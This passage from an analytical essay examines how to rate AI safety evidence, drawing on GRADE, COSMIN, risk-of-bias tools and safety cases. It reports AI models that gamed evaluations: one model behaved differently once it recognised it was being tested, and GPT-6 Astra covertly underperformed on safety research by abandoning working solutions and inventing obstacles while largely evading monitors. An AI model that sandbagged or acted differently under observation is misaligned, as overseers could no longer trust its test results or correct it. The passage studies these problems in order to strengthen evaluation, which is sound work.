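No instrument fully covers any of the six. BetterBench gives credit for wording the same question in several ways, which helps when a model fails because of one awkward phrase, but it has no criterion on tools, number of attempts or further training. Bean and colleagues want developers to find out why models fail, and a good error analysis might expose a model that was deliberately underperforming. Yu and colleagues recommend automated searches for prompts that get past a model's guardrails, and they recommend stating the benchmark's assumptions about deployment. AQAT:RoB rates whether researchers specified their outcomes in advance, but it doesn't rate conflicts of interest.

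Of these instruments, BenchRisk covers developers' incentives most thoroughly. Several of its failure modes concern companies that raise their scores by running a benchmark without limit, exploiting known patterns in the prompts or building the grader into their product. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist also has items for detecting agents that score without doing the work. Inflated scores are often the main worry, but in some safety tests a score that is too low is more dangerous.

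### Which errors give false reassurance

On a capability leaderboard, a flaw that lowers a model's score is conservative, because the developer gets less credit than it deserves and users get a better model than they expected. In a test of a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, the same flaw makes the model look safer than it is. In a refusal test, where a high score is reassuring, a flaw that raises the score has this effect.

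| Kind of test | What a high score suggests | Flaw that lowers the score | Flaw that raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability leaderboard | The model is useful | Undersells the model | Oversells the model |
| Dangerous ability | The model could do harm | False reassurance | False alarm |
| Refusal of harmful requests | The model is safe | False alarm | False reassurance |

Yu and colleagues similarly note that general progress may not improve a model's safety ranking. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but a safety benchmark may rank it lower because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon.

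Contamination can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on the test. If a model has trained on leaked virology questions, a test of dangerous capabilities will exaggerate its ability. The company may then add unnecessary safeguards, which is wasteful but doesn't put the public at risk. If the model has instead trained on the prompts of a refusal test, it may refuse those prompts but answer reworded versions, so its score gives false reassurance. BetterBench awards the same points for a canary string in both kinds of test.

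A procedure's rating can even reverse depending on the claim being tested. Ye and colleagues see a risk of bias when researchers correct patients' spelling, split a complicated question into parts or have a system prompt reorganise it, since real patients wouldn't get that help. This is right if the claim is that patients get good answers. But if the claim is that the chatbot can't help a novice make a poison, a study that ruled out such help would be biased, because someone who badly wants the answer will fix the spelling and split up the question.

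Reviewers of safety evidence would have to write down the claim before rating anything, then record which way each flaw biases the result. RoB 2 has an optional question about the likely direction of bias in each domain, but AQAT:RoB only has ratings of low, high and unclear risk.

### How much the setup can matter

A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software around it. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, the harness determines which tools the model can reach, what it remembers between requests and how it manages its context. A weak harness can make a model appear to lack an ability it has.

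ARC-AGI-3 gives an unusually clear measurement of this effect. The benchmark, launched in March 2026, puts models into unfamiliar puzzle environments without giving them the rules or the goal. Its organiser, the ARC Prize Foundation, has run the same model with two setups. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

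| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% | 30.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |

The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Faisal (2026) also notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the perfect score required the adapter. OpenAI produced the higher GPT-5.6 Sol figure itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each action, which seems harsher than the standard setup ARC Prize describes for Astra, so the first row may not be strictly comparable with the others.

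Sol's score rose almost fivefold without any change to the model. For GPT-6 Astra, the better setup was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A tester who saw only the lower score could not assume that the setup behind the higher one was too expensive for an attacker.

ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning, so these gaps show how large an elicitation error can be, but not how large it is in any particular test of dangerous capabilities. Memory between steps probably matters less for short questions about laboratory problems than for ARC-AGI-3, but it may matter just as much for an agent that spends hours trying to break into a network. If a hacking test had the same gap as GPT-6 Astra's, a company that adds safeguards to any model scoring 80% would release the model without them if it tested with the standard setup.

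ARC Prize has a good reason for using a standard harness: it told The Decoder that it avoids provider-specific settings in order to compare models fairly. What counts as fair is still debatable, and one dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage. Both sides have a case when the results are for a leaderboard. In a test for dangerous capabilities, fairness between models hardly matters, and testers should use the strongest setup that a plausible attacker could get.

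That setup may involve more than one model. McGregor and colleagues report that in the original ARC competition, the 2020 systems together solved 49% of the puzzles, more than the 44.5% that the top three systems of 2024 averaged individually. Someone who can check answers, for example by seeing whether stolen credentials work, could similarly try several weak models until one succeeds, a risk that testing each model separately would miss.

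### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave. If the model behaves better when it notices them, the test will understate how often it misbehaves in real use. The test can also overstate misbehavior, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may play a villainous role that it would refuse if it thought the situation was real.

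In an early measurement, reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from automated tests of its behaviour. It may have recognised tests more often than that, since a model can do so without mentioning it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to this recognition, misbehaviour increased in some of the tests. This result is better evidence than the 13% figure because the researchers changed one thing in one model and observed the effect. It isn't conclusive, because suppressing the patterns might have affected the model's judgement in other ways.

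Participants in a medical trial may behave differently if they know which treatment they are getting, so RoB 2 has reviewers consider whether they knew. In an AI test the model is the participant, but the blinding item in AQAT:RoB covers only the evaluators and researchers. The validity checklists come a little closer to addressing the problem, since more realistic tasks would give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. But a task can look realistic to an expert reviewer and still contain a pattern that the model has learned to associate with tests.

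### Models that do worse than they can

Deliberate underperformance has a more predictable direction. It lowers scores, so in a danger test it gives false reassurance.

OpenAI measured a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. They gave it matched coding tasks, described as safety research in one version and capabilities research in the other. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

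Because the tasks matched, their difficulty can't explain the difference. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks. A refusal would also have been easier to interpret, because a grader can count refusals separately, while a covert failure looks like a lack of ability.

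Astra completed about three-eighths fewer items under the safety description. If a danger test produced the same proportional drop, a model capable of 80% of the tasks would score 50%. The 50% figure is only an illustration, because OpenAI's tasks were research work rather than tests of dangerous abilities. But a model that holds back on safety research might also hold back when a tester asks it to write malware.

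Matched tasks can also miss underperformance, because they reveal it only when the model performs better under one description than under the other. A model that underperformed equally under both would show no gap and would pass the check as easily as a model performing at full ability. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the scores would stay consistent if the model underperformed by the same amount each time.

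### Results that nobody sees

A company that runs several tests can choose which to publish. If it runs five independent tests for a dangerous ability that its model has, and each has a 30% chance of missing the ability, the chance that at least one test misses it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A company that published only its most reassuring result could therefore usually publish a test that missed the ability, even though each test has a 70% chance of detecting it. A reviewer who examined the published test might find nothing wrong with it.

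The number of unpublished attempts can be large. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private model variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many variants inflates a leaderboard score, and choosing the least alarming of many danger test results would similarly understate a model's danger.

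Outsiders can sometimes spot an omission. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work. This doesn't mean that the result was bad, or even that OpenAI ran the test. Readers could notice the omission only because they knew GDPval existed, so they would not notice if a developer left a private danger test out of a system card.

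Reuel and colleagues list this problem among their open challenges. They say companies can report whichever benchmarks they like without giving a reason, particularly on topics such as fairness and safety. They suggest publication by independent bodies, incentives such as government contracts, and laws that require reporting. ARC Prize is an example of an independent body that publishes results. OpenAI led its launch material for GPT-6 Astra with 99.9%, but ARC Prize published both scores the same day, along with a table of every reasoning level it had run, according to The Next Web.

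Some dangers go unreported because nobody tested for them. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found a statement of which risks were left out in only 72 (34%). Readers of the others may assume that a good score covers more risks than it does.

### Developers who test their own models

A company that tests its own model chooses the setup, the grader and when to stop. It has good reason to try hard when the score goes on a leaderboard. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a high score may delay a release or require expensive safeguards, so the company gains more from stopping early. It can do so without cheating, because a team may see no reason to spend another week on a test that already gives the answer it expected.

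For the December 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, independent experts graded eight companies' practices. None got more than a C+ overall. The index found that more companies were having their models evaluated for serious risks, but that the outside reviews were far from independent. These are expert opinions about practices, so they show an opportunity for bias but not how much it changed any result. An outside review can also carry more authority than it deserves. Ye and colleagues note that companies have cited peer-reviewed evaluations as proof that their models were "independently audited".

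Safety evidence adds another argument for recording conflicts of interest, which the Alberta group stopped rating. If a paper gives few details about elicitation, knowing who ran the test at least suggests which way the missing details might bias the result.

However, independent testers can lack the developer's knowledge of how to get the best from a model. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with an independent organisation's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter designed around OpenAI's own interface. An outside tester with basic access could therefore make a model look less dangerous than the company's own tests would. The best arrangement is probably an outside team with the developer's tools and, ideally, some of its engineers' time.

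Readers can already compare a company's danger tests with its capability results, which show what setup the company considers best. If the danger tests gave the model fewer attempts, less memory or weaker tools, the company should have to explain why.

### When the tested version is not the deployed one

Safety tests take time, and developers often keep training a model while the tests are running. They may also change the instructions, tools or safeguards around it. Depending on what changed, the results can overstate or understate the product's danger. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak test without the public product's extra safeguards, which probably makes the product look less safe than it is. If a company tests an early version and then makes the model more capable, the results give false reassurance.

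Two versions of a model can score very differently, as OpenAI's o3 shows. In December 2024, a preview scored 88% on the original ARC puzzles with what McGregor and colleagues call a "comparatively infinite" computing budget. They put the score at 53% after allowing for that budget. But the lower figure matches what ARC Prize measured in April 2025 for the released o3, which OpenAI had confirmed was a different model from the preview. The 35-point gap therefore reflects both a smaller budget and a different model, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate their effects.

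In that case the public got a weaker model than the preview in the headlines. For a dangerous ability, the preview's score would have been the cautious one to use. The software around a model is also part of the version. If a company sells a model with preserved reasoning but tests it for danger without that feature, the deployed system is stronger than the one tested, even though the model is the same.

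### Were the instruments meant for this?

Most of the instruments were never meant to assess safety evidence, which is a fair defence of what they omit but also a reason not to use their ratings as a verdict on that evidence. Reuel and colleagues scored only what a benchmark's developers control, and those developers can't decide how hard a company tries to elicit a model's abilities or which version it releases. Ye and colleagues designed their tool for medical studies in which people rate the answers.

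It is less convincing for BenchRisk. McGregor and colleagues start by asking whether a language model is safe to deploy, and define their scope as every failure mode likely to lead someone to a false inference about a model's properties. If testers don't try hard enough to elicit a capability and then conclude that the model lacks it, they have made such an inference. Since anyone can propose a failure mode, BenchRisk could add weak elicitation as one without changing its method.

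Benchmark developers also have more influence than the defence implies. BetterBench gives credit for release requirements, the rules that users must follow when they publish results. Its example is version 0.5 of MLCommons' safety benchmark, whose rules bar companies from training on the test data and require them to retract results if they discover that they did. Violators may face a public correction or a permanent ban. The developers of a danger test could similarly require users to name the model version, describe the setup and report every run.

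### What an added item could fix

Some of the gaps would shrink if reports gave reviewers more to check, but closing the others requires working with the model itself or seeing the developer's records.

| Problem | What a reviewer could check in a report | What needs access |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Whether the setup was as strong as in the company's capability results | Trying stronger tools, more attempts or further training |
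| Evaluation awareness | Whether testers looked for signs of it, and how often they found any | Reading the model's full reasoning and studying its internal workings |
| Deliberate underperformance | Whether testers compared matched tasks under different descriptions | Training the model on correct solutions to see whether its score jumps |
| Unpublished tests | Whether every test in a plan published beforehand has a result | The developer's records of all its runs |
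| Developers testing their own models | Who ran the tests, who paid and who could block publication | A repeat of key tests by an outside team |
| Different version | Which version the company tested and what changed afterwards | Running some of the tests again on the released version |

An added item would help most with unpublished tests and version mismatch, because a company can state a plan or a version number in a line or two. Both still depend on the company's honesty, since it could register a plan after seeing the results of a private trial run. For evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, an item can show only that testers looked for them. A good answer would justify some confidence, but testers could report the same result for a model that hid its awareness well as for one that had none.

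Adding an item also doesn't guarantee that companies will supply the information. The STREAM reporting standard has a criterion for elicitation. Reed and colleagues checked three company reports, and none fully met this criterion, though all three predate the standard.

Reviewers would have to decide how to rate evaluations that leave out details of their methods. Under AQAT:RoB, they rate a poorly reported domain as "unclear", which is reasonable when the missing detail could have pushed the result either way. But in a test for dangerous capabilities, poor elicitation can only make a model look less able than it is. If a company reports that its model didn't show the capability but doesn't describe how it tried to elicit it, "high risk of bias, towards reassurance" would be a more accurate rating than "unclear".

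## Could a GRADE-like system rate safety evidence?

A rating such as "high risk of bias, towards reassurance" applies to a single result. A company deciding whether to release a model usually has several results of different kinds and needs to know how far to trust them together. In medicine, reviewers use GRADE to make that judgment. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for AI safety evidence, but one research team has adapted GRADE to another part of machine learning.

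*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) reviews 2,289 reports on routing, which means choosing the part of a model, the model or the AI agent that should handle a piece of work. The team built its own risk-of-bias tool and judged 38% of the reported comparisons to be at high risk. It then graded eight findings using GRADE's five reasons for rating down, and rated one moderate, three low and four very low. In a pilot on 48 reports, overall risk-of-bias judgements agreed with a kappa of 0.66, although the paper attributes these judgements to two reviewers in one place and to automated evaluations in another.

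So people can grade claims that rest on benchmarks. The argument for doing the same with safety evidence has five premises:

1. Several studies bear on one stated claim.
2. Reviewers can judge the studies' flaws from what developers disclose.
3. Reviewers can find all the results.
4. The system tested is the system deployed.
5. Someone independent does the rating.

### Testing the premises

Reviewers can use GRADE even when they don't have several similar studies. They can apply it to a single trial, and NHMRC notes that it works for narrative as well as statistical syntheses. This matters because an AI company's tests of a model rarely repeat each other, and the company may replace the model within months, whereas the review of flight stockings had nine trials of much the same treatment. It is harder to state the claim being graded. No study can test "the model is safe", so reviewers would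 need a more specific claim that several studies can test, such as "the model refuses at least 98% of harmful requests from ordinary users".

For some safety claims, there may be no evidence to grade. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that concern EU regulators. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The count excludes companies' private tests, but a grader who saw only public benchmarks would have had to record "no evidence" for these three capabilities.

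**Judging flaws from disclosure.** In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reviewed nine safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. The EU's rules for the most capable models don't require developers to publish much more. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies that sign may publish a summary of their report on a model and remove whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

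Companies have good reason to keep dangerous details secret, but the rater could be a regulator. Under the same Code, companies keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. So the premise is nearly true for a regulator, but mostly false for everyone else.

Medicine has registries where researchers announce trials in advance, so reviewers can notice when a result never appears. AI safety has no such registry. According to NHMRC, reviewers have more reason to suspect reporting bias when industry sponsored the studies or when the question is so new that only early, favourable findings are available. Both descriptions fit most AI companies' tests of their own models, so a strict reviewer would almost always lower the evidence's rating by one level for reporting bias.

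A penalty that applies to every company gives readers little information about any one of them. It would still give companies a reason to register their tests, since those that did could avoid it. The Code's requirement to keep records for at least ten years after release also helps, but it applies to evaluations conducted under the Code and might not cover an informal trial run that a team abandoned.

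Unlike a tablet, which has the same ingredients in the trial and in the pharmacy, an AI product may change even after release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on another company's model, which that company can update without notice. The tested and released versions don't have to be identical, because reviewers can treat a version change as indirectness and judge how serious it is. A company could rerun a fixed part of each test on the released version, and the grade could name that version and lapse when it changes.

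**Independent raters.** The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Signatories must use such evaluators unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they cannot find any after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get limited access, information and time.

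These restrictions hinder testers more than they would graders, who need the records of a test but not access to the model. When grading medical evidence, good practice is for two people to grade each outcome separately and then discuss it. Two qualified people from outside the industry would be easier to find than a whole testing team, but someone other than the developer should pay them.

Disclosure and complete results are the premises in most doubt. Only a body that can demand a company's records is likely to satisfy both.

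### GRADE's reasons for rating down, in AI terms

| GRADE's reason | What it would cover in AI | Reviewers would rate down if, for example, |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how someone built or ran the test | The grading software misses harmful answers, or testers made little effort to draw out an ability |
| Inconsistency | Unexplained disagreement between tests of the same claim | Two similar benchmarks put the rate of harmful answers at 1% and 12% |
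| Indirectness | Differences from deployment in users, requests, model version, safeguards or outcome | Single machine-written prompts stand in for long conversations with people |
| Imprecision | Too few independent trials for the decision | The range of likely rates includes both acceptable and unacceptable ones |
| Publication bias | Tests whose results reviewers cannot see | The developer published no list of planned tests |

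Some problems could go in two rows, so reviewers would have to pick one and use it consistently. Deliberate underperformance fits best under risk of bias, because it distorts the measurement of ability. Evaluation awareness fits under indirectness when a model behaves differently in tests than with users.

Inconsistency between studies is easy to confuse with a model's own unpredictability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that the same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. This variation is a property of the agent, and repeated runs will measure it. Two agents with the same average score can differ in this respect, which matters for safety because a company can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails, but can't do so when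 the failures change from run to run.

How indirect a benchmark's evidence is depends on the claim it is used to support. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as close to each other as to the real queries, by measures of similarity in wording and meaning. This makes them indirect evidence about ordinary use. They may be much closer to what attackers type, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, sorts its evidence by directness and warns that this is not a ranking of quality. A direct study can still be a poor one, so a grader should report directness and quality separately.

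To rate imprecision, reviewers have to know what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful output on four of 328 prompts. Treating each prompt as one trial gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, for a total of 1,640, and didn't report how many answers were harmful. The card therefore lacks the rate of harm per answer, which matters most to users because answers are what they receive.

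GRADE also allows reviewers to raise a grade when the likely biases work against the finding. For example, if testers attacked a model without the extra safeguards used in the product and rarely succeeded, the product should resist those attacks at least as well. This is probably the only GRADE reason for raising a grade that AI developers could often use.

### Where the grade should start

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty in GRADE because randomisation helps to show that the treatment caused the difference in outcomes. But many safety claims are not about causes. For example, estimating how often a product gives harmful answers requires a representative sample of its use, but no comparison group. GRADE already has versions for prognosis and diagnostic tests, in which evidence from well-designed studies can start at high certainty without randomisation.

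When a safety claim is about cause and effect, AI researchers can often randomise more easily than doctors can. A company could randomly send half of its traffic through a new filter and compare the number of harmful answers with and without it. In human uplift studies, researchers give some people an AI model and others only internet search, then compare how well the two groups perform a task.

Claims that a model lacks an ability fit neither design. For these, Kaur proposes using a positive control, which is a model known to have the ability. Suppose testers find the ability in 90% of the models that have it and wrongly report it in 10% of those that don't. If they find nothing in a new model, the odds that it has the ability fall ninefold, since (1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 1/9. If they would wrongly report the ability in 85% of models without it, the odds fall only by a third, so a high detection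 rate is not enough. Kaur says laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how well their testers do on them. The calculation also assumes that the new model doesn't recognise the test and hide its ability.

The starting level can decide the grade, as an inconsistency in *Not Every Input Needs Everything* shows. According to its methods section, comparisons between routing methods start at low, but according to the caption of its results table, all findings start at high. One comparison is graded low, with serious concerns about both risk of bias and indirectness. That grade is right if the comparison started at high, but it should be very low if the comparison started at low.

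Starting all safety evidence at a high rating seems better than starting some of it at low. If reviewers started benchmarks at low because the prompts aren't a sample of real use, and then rated them down for indirectness, they would count one flaw twice. Starting at high also makes reviewers name each reason for doubt, so the developer knows what to fix.

### COSMIN, the system for measuring instruments

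A benchmark is more like a medical questionnaire than a treatment. Medical researchers rate questionnaires and similar instruments with COSMIN (Consensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement Instruments). Prinsen, Mokkink and colleagues describe the procedure in *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures* (2018).

Reviewers collect the studies of a questionnaire and assess its properties one at a time, including content validity, reliability and responsiveness (whether the score changes when the patient's condition does). They use a risk-of-bias checklist to rate each study's methods as very good, adequate, doubtful or inadequate, and the lowest-rated item determines the study's rating. They then compare the combined results with a fixed standard. Finally, they grade the certainty of the evidence with a modified GRADE, in which certainty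 starts at high and can be lowered for four reasons. This version omits publication bias because studies of measurement have no registries.

Each property receives a rating and a level of certainty in the evidence for it, such as "reliability sufficient, low certainty". None of the AI instruments separates the two. Doing so would help a reviewer of AIR 2024, the benchmark of harmful requests, distinguish a grader that has done badly in good studies from one that nobody has studied properly. Responsiveness would also be simple to test, because researchers could weaken a model's refusal training by known amounts and check whether its score falls to match.

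COSMIN's rule on sample size would be strict for benchmarks. It lowers the rating of the evidence by one level when the studies of a property have between 50 and 100 participants in total, and by two when they have fewer than 50. For a benchmark, the participants are the models that take it. The researchers who judged benchmarks by how well their rankings agree tested 11 models, so their findings would lose two levels for imprecision alone.

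COSMIN is the closer model for rating a benchmark, but a good benchmark doesn't by itself show that a model is safe. Someone still has to weigh the benchmark's results for that model alongside the other evidence, which is what GRADE is for. Validation also goes out of date faster in AI than in medicine, because a grader that worked on last year's models may make mistakes when this year's models write in a different style. It would be sensible to rate benchmarks with something like COSMIN and use those ratings when grading a claim.

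An AI version of GRADE would need its own name. The GRADE Working Group discourages "modified GRADE approaches", and its minimum requirements refer to health effects, systematic reviews and explicit consideration of every reason for rating up or down.

### What zero failures can show

Safety tests often end without a single failure, especially for the most serious harms. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

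(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur applies it to AdvBench, where a clean result on all 520 prompts is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or about one in 174.

| Trials with no failures | Highest rate still plausible | Failures this allows per 100,000 such requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
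| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

These numbers are manageable for common harms. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, then by Kaur's formula 520 prompts without a failure cut the odds of the higher rate about 14-fold. If it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.3. For a harm that would be intolerable even once in a million requests, no benchmark of realistic size could provide enough assurance, so asking for more prompts would not solve the problem.

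The bound can also be too optimistic. If the grading software catches only half of the harmful answers, the highest plausible rate doubles to 6/n. Prompts written from the same template are not independent, so 3,000 of them may provide only as much information as 1,000 independent prompts. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, so a clean result puts no limit on the rate in deployment if harmful answers come mostly from a kind of request that the test left out.

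### One claim, worked through to a grade

Suppose a company states that "this model refuses harmful requests in deployment". It supports the claim with a result on AIR 2024, product monitoring, and a red-team exercise in which people try to make the model misbehave. All the results below are invented.

The reviewers first need a claim with a threshold. They settle on the claim that ordinary users of the released product get harmful help less than 2% of the time when they make a harmful request.

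AIR 2024 has 5,694 prompts, and the grading software finds harmful help in 57 answers, or 1.0%. The prompts fall into 314 categories of about 18 each, so they are not fully independent. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0.1, the benchmark is equivalent to about 2,100 independent prompts, and the interval runs from roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. The whole interval is below the threshold, so imprecision is not a problem. But if the software missed half of the harmful answers, the true rate would be 2%. The reviewers take off one level for risk of bias and another for indirectness, because these are single prompts mostly written by a language model, which leaves this evidence, on its own, at low certainty.

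The monitoring evidence is more direct. The company samples 100,000 conversations at random, its software flags 400 harmful requests, and people who read the answers find harmful help in six. The rate is 1.5%, with an interval of about 0.6% to 3.2%. The reviewers take off one level for imprecision, because that range includes the threshold, and another for risk of bias, because the software may miss disguised requests, which are also the ones most likely to get past the model's training. If it missed 50 such requests and the model helped with ten, the true rate would be 16 in 450, or 3.6%. After the two deductions, this evidence is also rated low.

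In the red-team exercise, specialists run 40 separate campaigns and get harmful help in six, or 15%. This doesn't contradict the other results, because specialists are not ordinary users and a campaign may contain a hundred attempts. Kaur warns against counting each attempt as a trial, because an attacker bases each attempt on the one before. The reviewers don't use this evidence to assess the claim about ordinary use.

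The two remaining results agree, but both depend on software to find harm, so both could be too low for the same reason. Their agreement therefore doesn't raise the grade. The company also published no list of planned tests, so the reviewers take off a level for publication bias, which makes the final grade very low.

A developer could improve on this in steps. The table assumes that the results stay as favourable as before.

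| What the company does | Concern it removes | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | None | Very low |
| Registers its tests in advance and reports them all | Publication bias | Low |
| Has people read enough unflagged conversations to estimate what the software missed | Risk of bias | Moderate |
| Enlarges the sample to about 575,000 conversations, with some 2,300 harmful requests | Imprecision | High |

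The red-team result tests a different claim, that skilled attackers cannot get harmful help. If others can reproduce the six successes, reviewers can be highly certain that this claim is false. If all 40 campaigns had failed, that would have justified much less certainty that the claim was true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about red-teaming in general, and adds that results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use.

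Rare, severe harms need a third claim. If none of the 400 flagged requests concerned biological weapons, the monitoring provides no evidence about that risk, just as the stockings trials provided none about deaths. The company's original sentence covers all three claims, and a single grade for it would hide the differences between them.

### GRADE's own record

Raters who use GRADE agree fairly well, at least when they are trained. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses* (2013), Mustafa and colleagues had 10 research students and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group rate the evidence for 16 outcomes. Agreement between two raters was about 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when they gave only a first impression. It rose to 0.66 for the students and 0.72 for the members when they followed GRADE. Everyday users probably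 do worse, because they often rely on a single statistic to judge inconsistency, ignore whether the sample is large enough, or treat each reason for rating down as all or nothing. The Working Group cites research showing that guideline developers in the United States applied its criteria inconsistently.

Its record on prediction is weaker. Gartlehner and colleagues (2016) tested an American version of GRADE in *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*. They took outcomes for which Cochrane reviews had high-certainty evidence and prepared 160 documents representing different levels of evidence. Reviewers graded the documents, and the researchers checked whether the estimates matched the high-certainty ones. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58 on a measure of how well they separated stable estimates from unstable ones, where 0.5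 is no better than chance. Estimates with high grades held up less often than experts expected, and estimates with low grades held up more often.

Kavanagh had pointed out this gap earlier, arguing in *The GRADE System for Rating Clinical Guidelines* (2009) that nobody had validated GRADE to the standard it sets for treatments. Its defenders can reply that the alternative is unexplained expert opinion, and that a written list of reasons lets others see where they disagree. Mustafa's results support that reply on consistency, but they don't show that the grades are right.

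Another worry is that nearly all AI safety evidence would get a low grade. None of the eight findings in *Not Every Input Needs Everything* received a high grade. If every company's evidence is graded low or very low, the grade won't help a regulator choose between companies, although the reasons listed for it might.

AI has one advantage over medicine in that graders could check their grades sooner. A company that claims its model gives harmful help less than 2% of the time can find out whether that is true within months of release, if it monitors use well. Graders could record their grades at release and later count how many claims at each level turned out to be wrong. In medicine, the trials that would allow this often take years.

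### Safety cases and probabilities

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power combine evidence in another way, by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues explain that a safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. An AI developer might divide the claim "the model cannot help with a serious cyberattack" into smaller claims about finding weaknesses, writing malicious code and avoiding detection, then support each with tests.

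A safety case can include material that GRADE has no obvious place for, such as a formal proof about one component or a study of a model's internal workings. It also makes the reasoning visible, so reviewers in the worked example would see that the company had used evidence about ordinary users to support a claim about everyone. But safety cases have no common scale for the strength of their evidence, and they are usually written by the developer, who has good reason to make them persuasive. Lee and colleagues propose that regulators or accredited outsiders check each case and that a registry store the approved versions.

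GRADE and safety cases fit together quite well, since reviewers could grade the evidence for each claim in a safety case. Combining the grades is harder. If a conclusion needs four independent claims to be true and each is 90% likely, the conclusion is only 66% likely (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Reviewers can't multiply four grades of "moderate" because GRADE's labels don't correspond to fixed probabilities.

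That is the case for using probabilities from the start. Nuclear engineers already do this in probabilistic risk assessment, which *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies to AI. Kaur shows how a probability can determine how much testing is needed. Suppose a regulator thinks an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and gives even odds that the model is unsafe. The evidence must then cut those odds 100-fold. If an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one half as often, this takes 915 trials without a failure. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it takes about 92,000.

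The even odds and the cost ratio are both guesses. For a harm that has never happened, two reasonable people might choose starting odds that differ a thousandfold, and their final figures would differ accordingly. GRADE avoids this false precision, but it leaves out how bad the harm would be. "High certainty that the rate is below one in 10,000" would be reassuring if the harm were rude answers, but not if it were help with a pandemic virus. Probabilities seem most useful when failures are frequent enough to count, and grades when the main doubts are about the quality of the tests.

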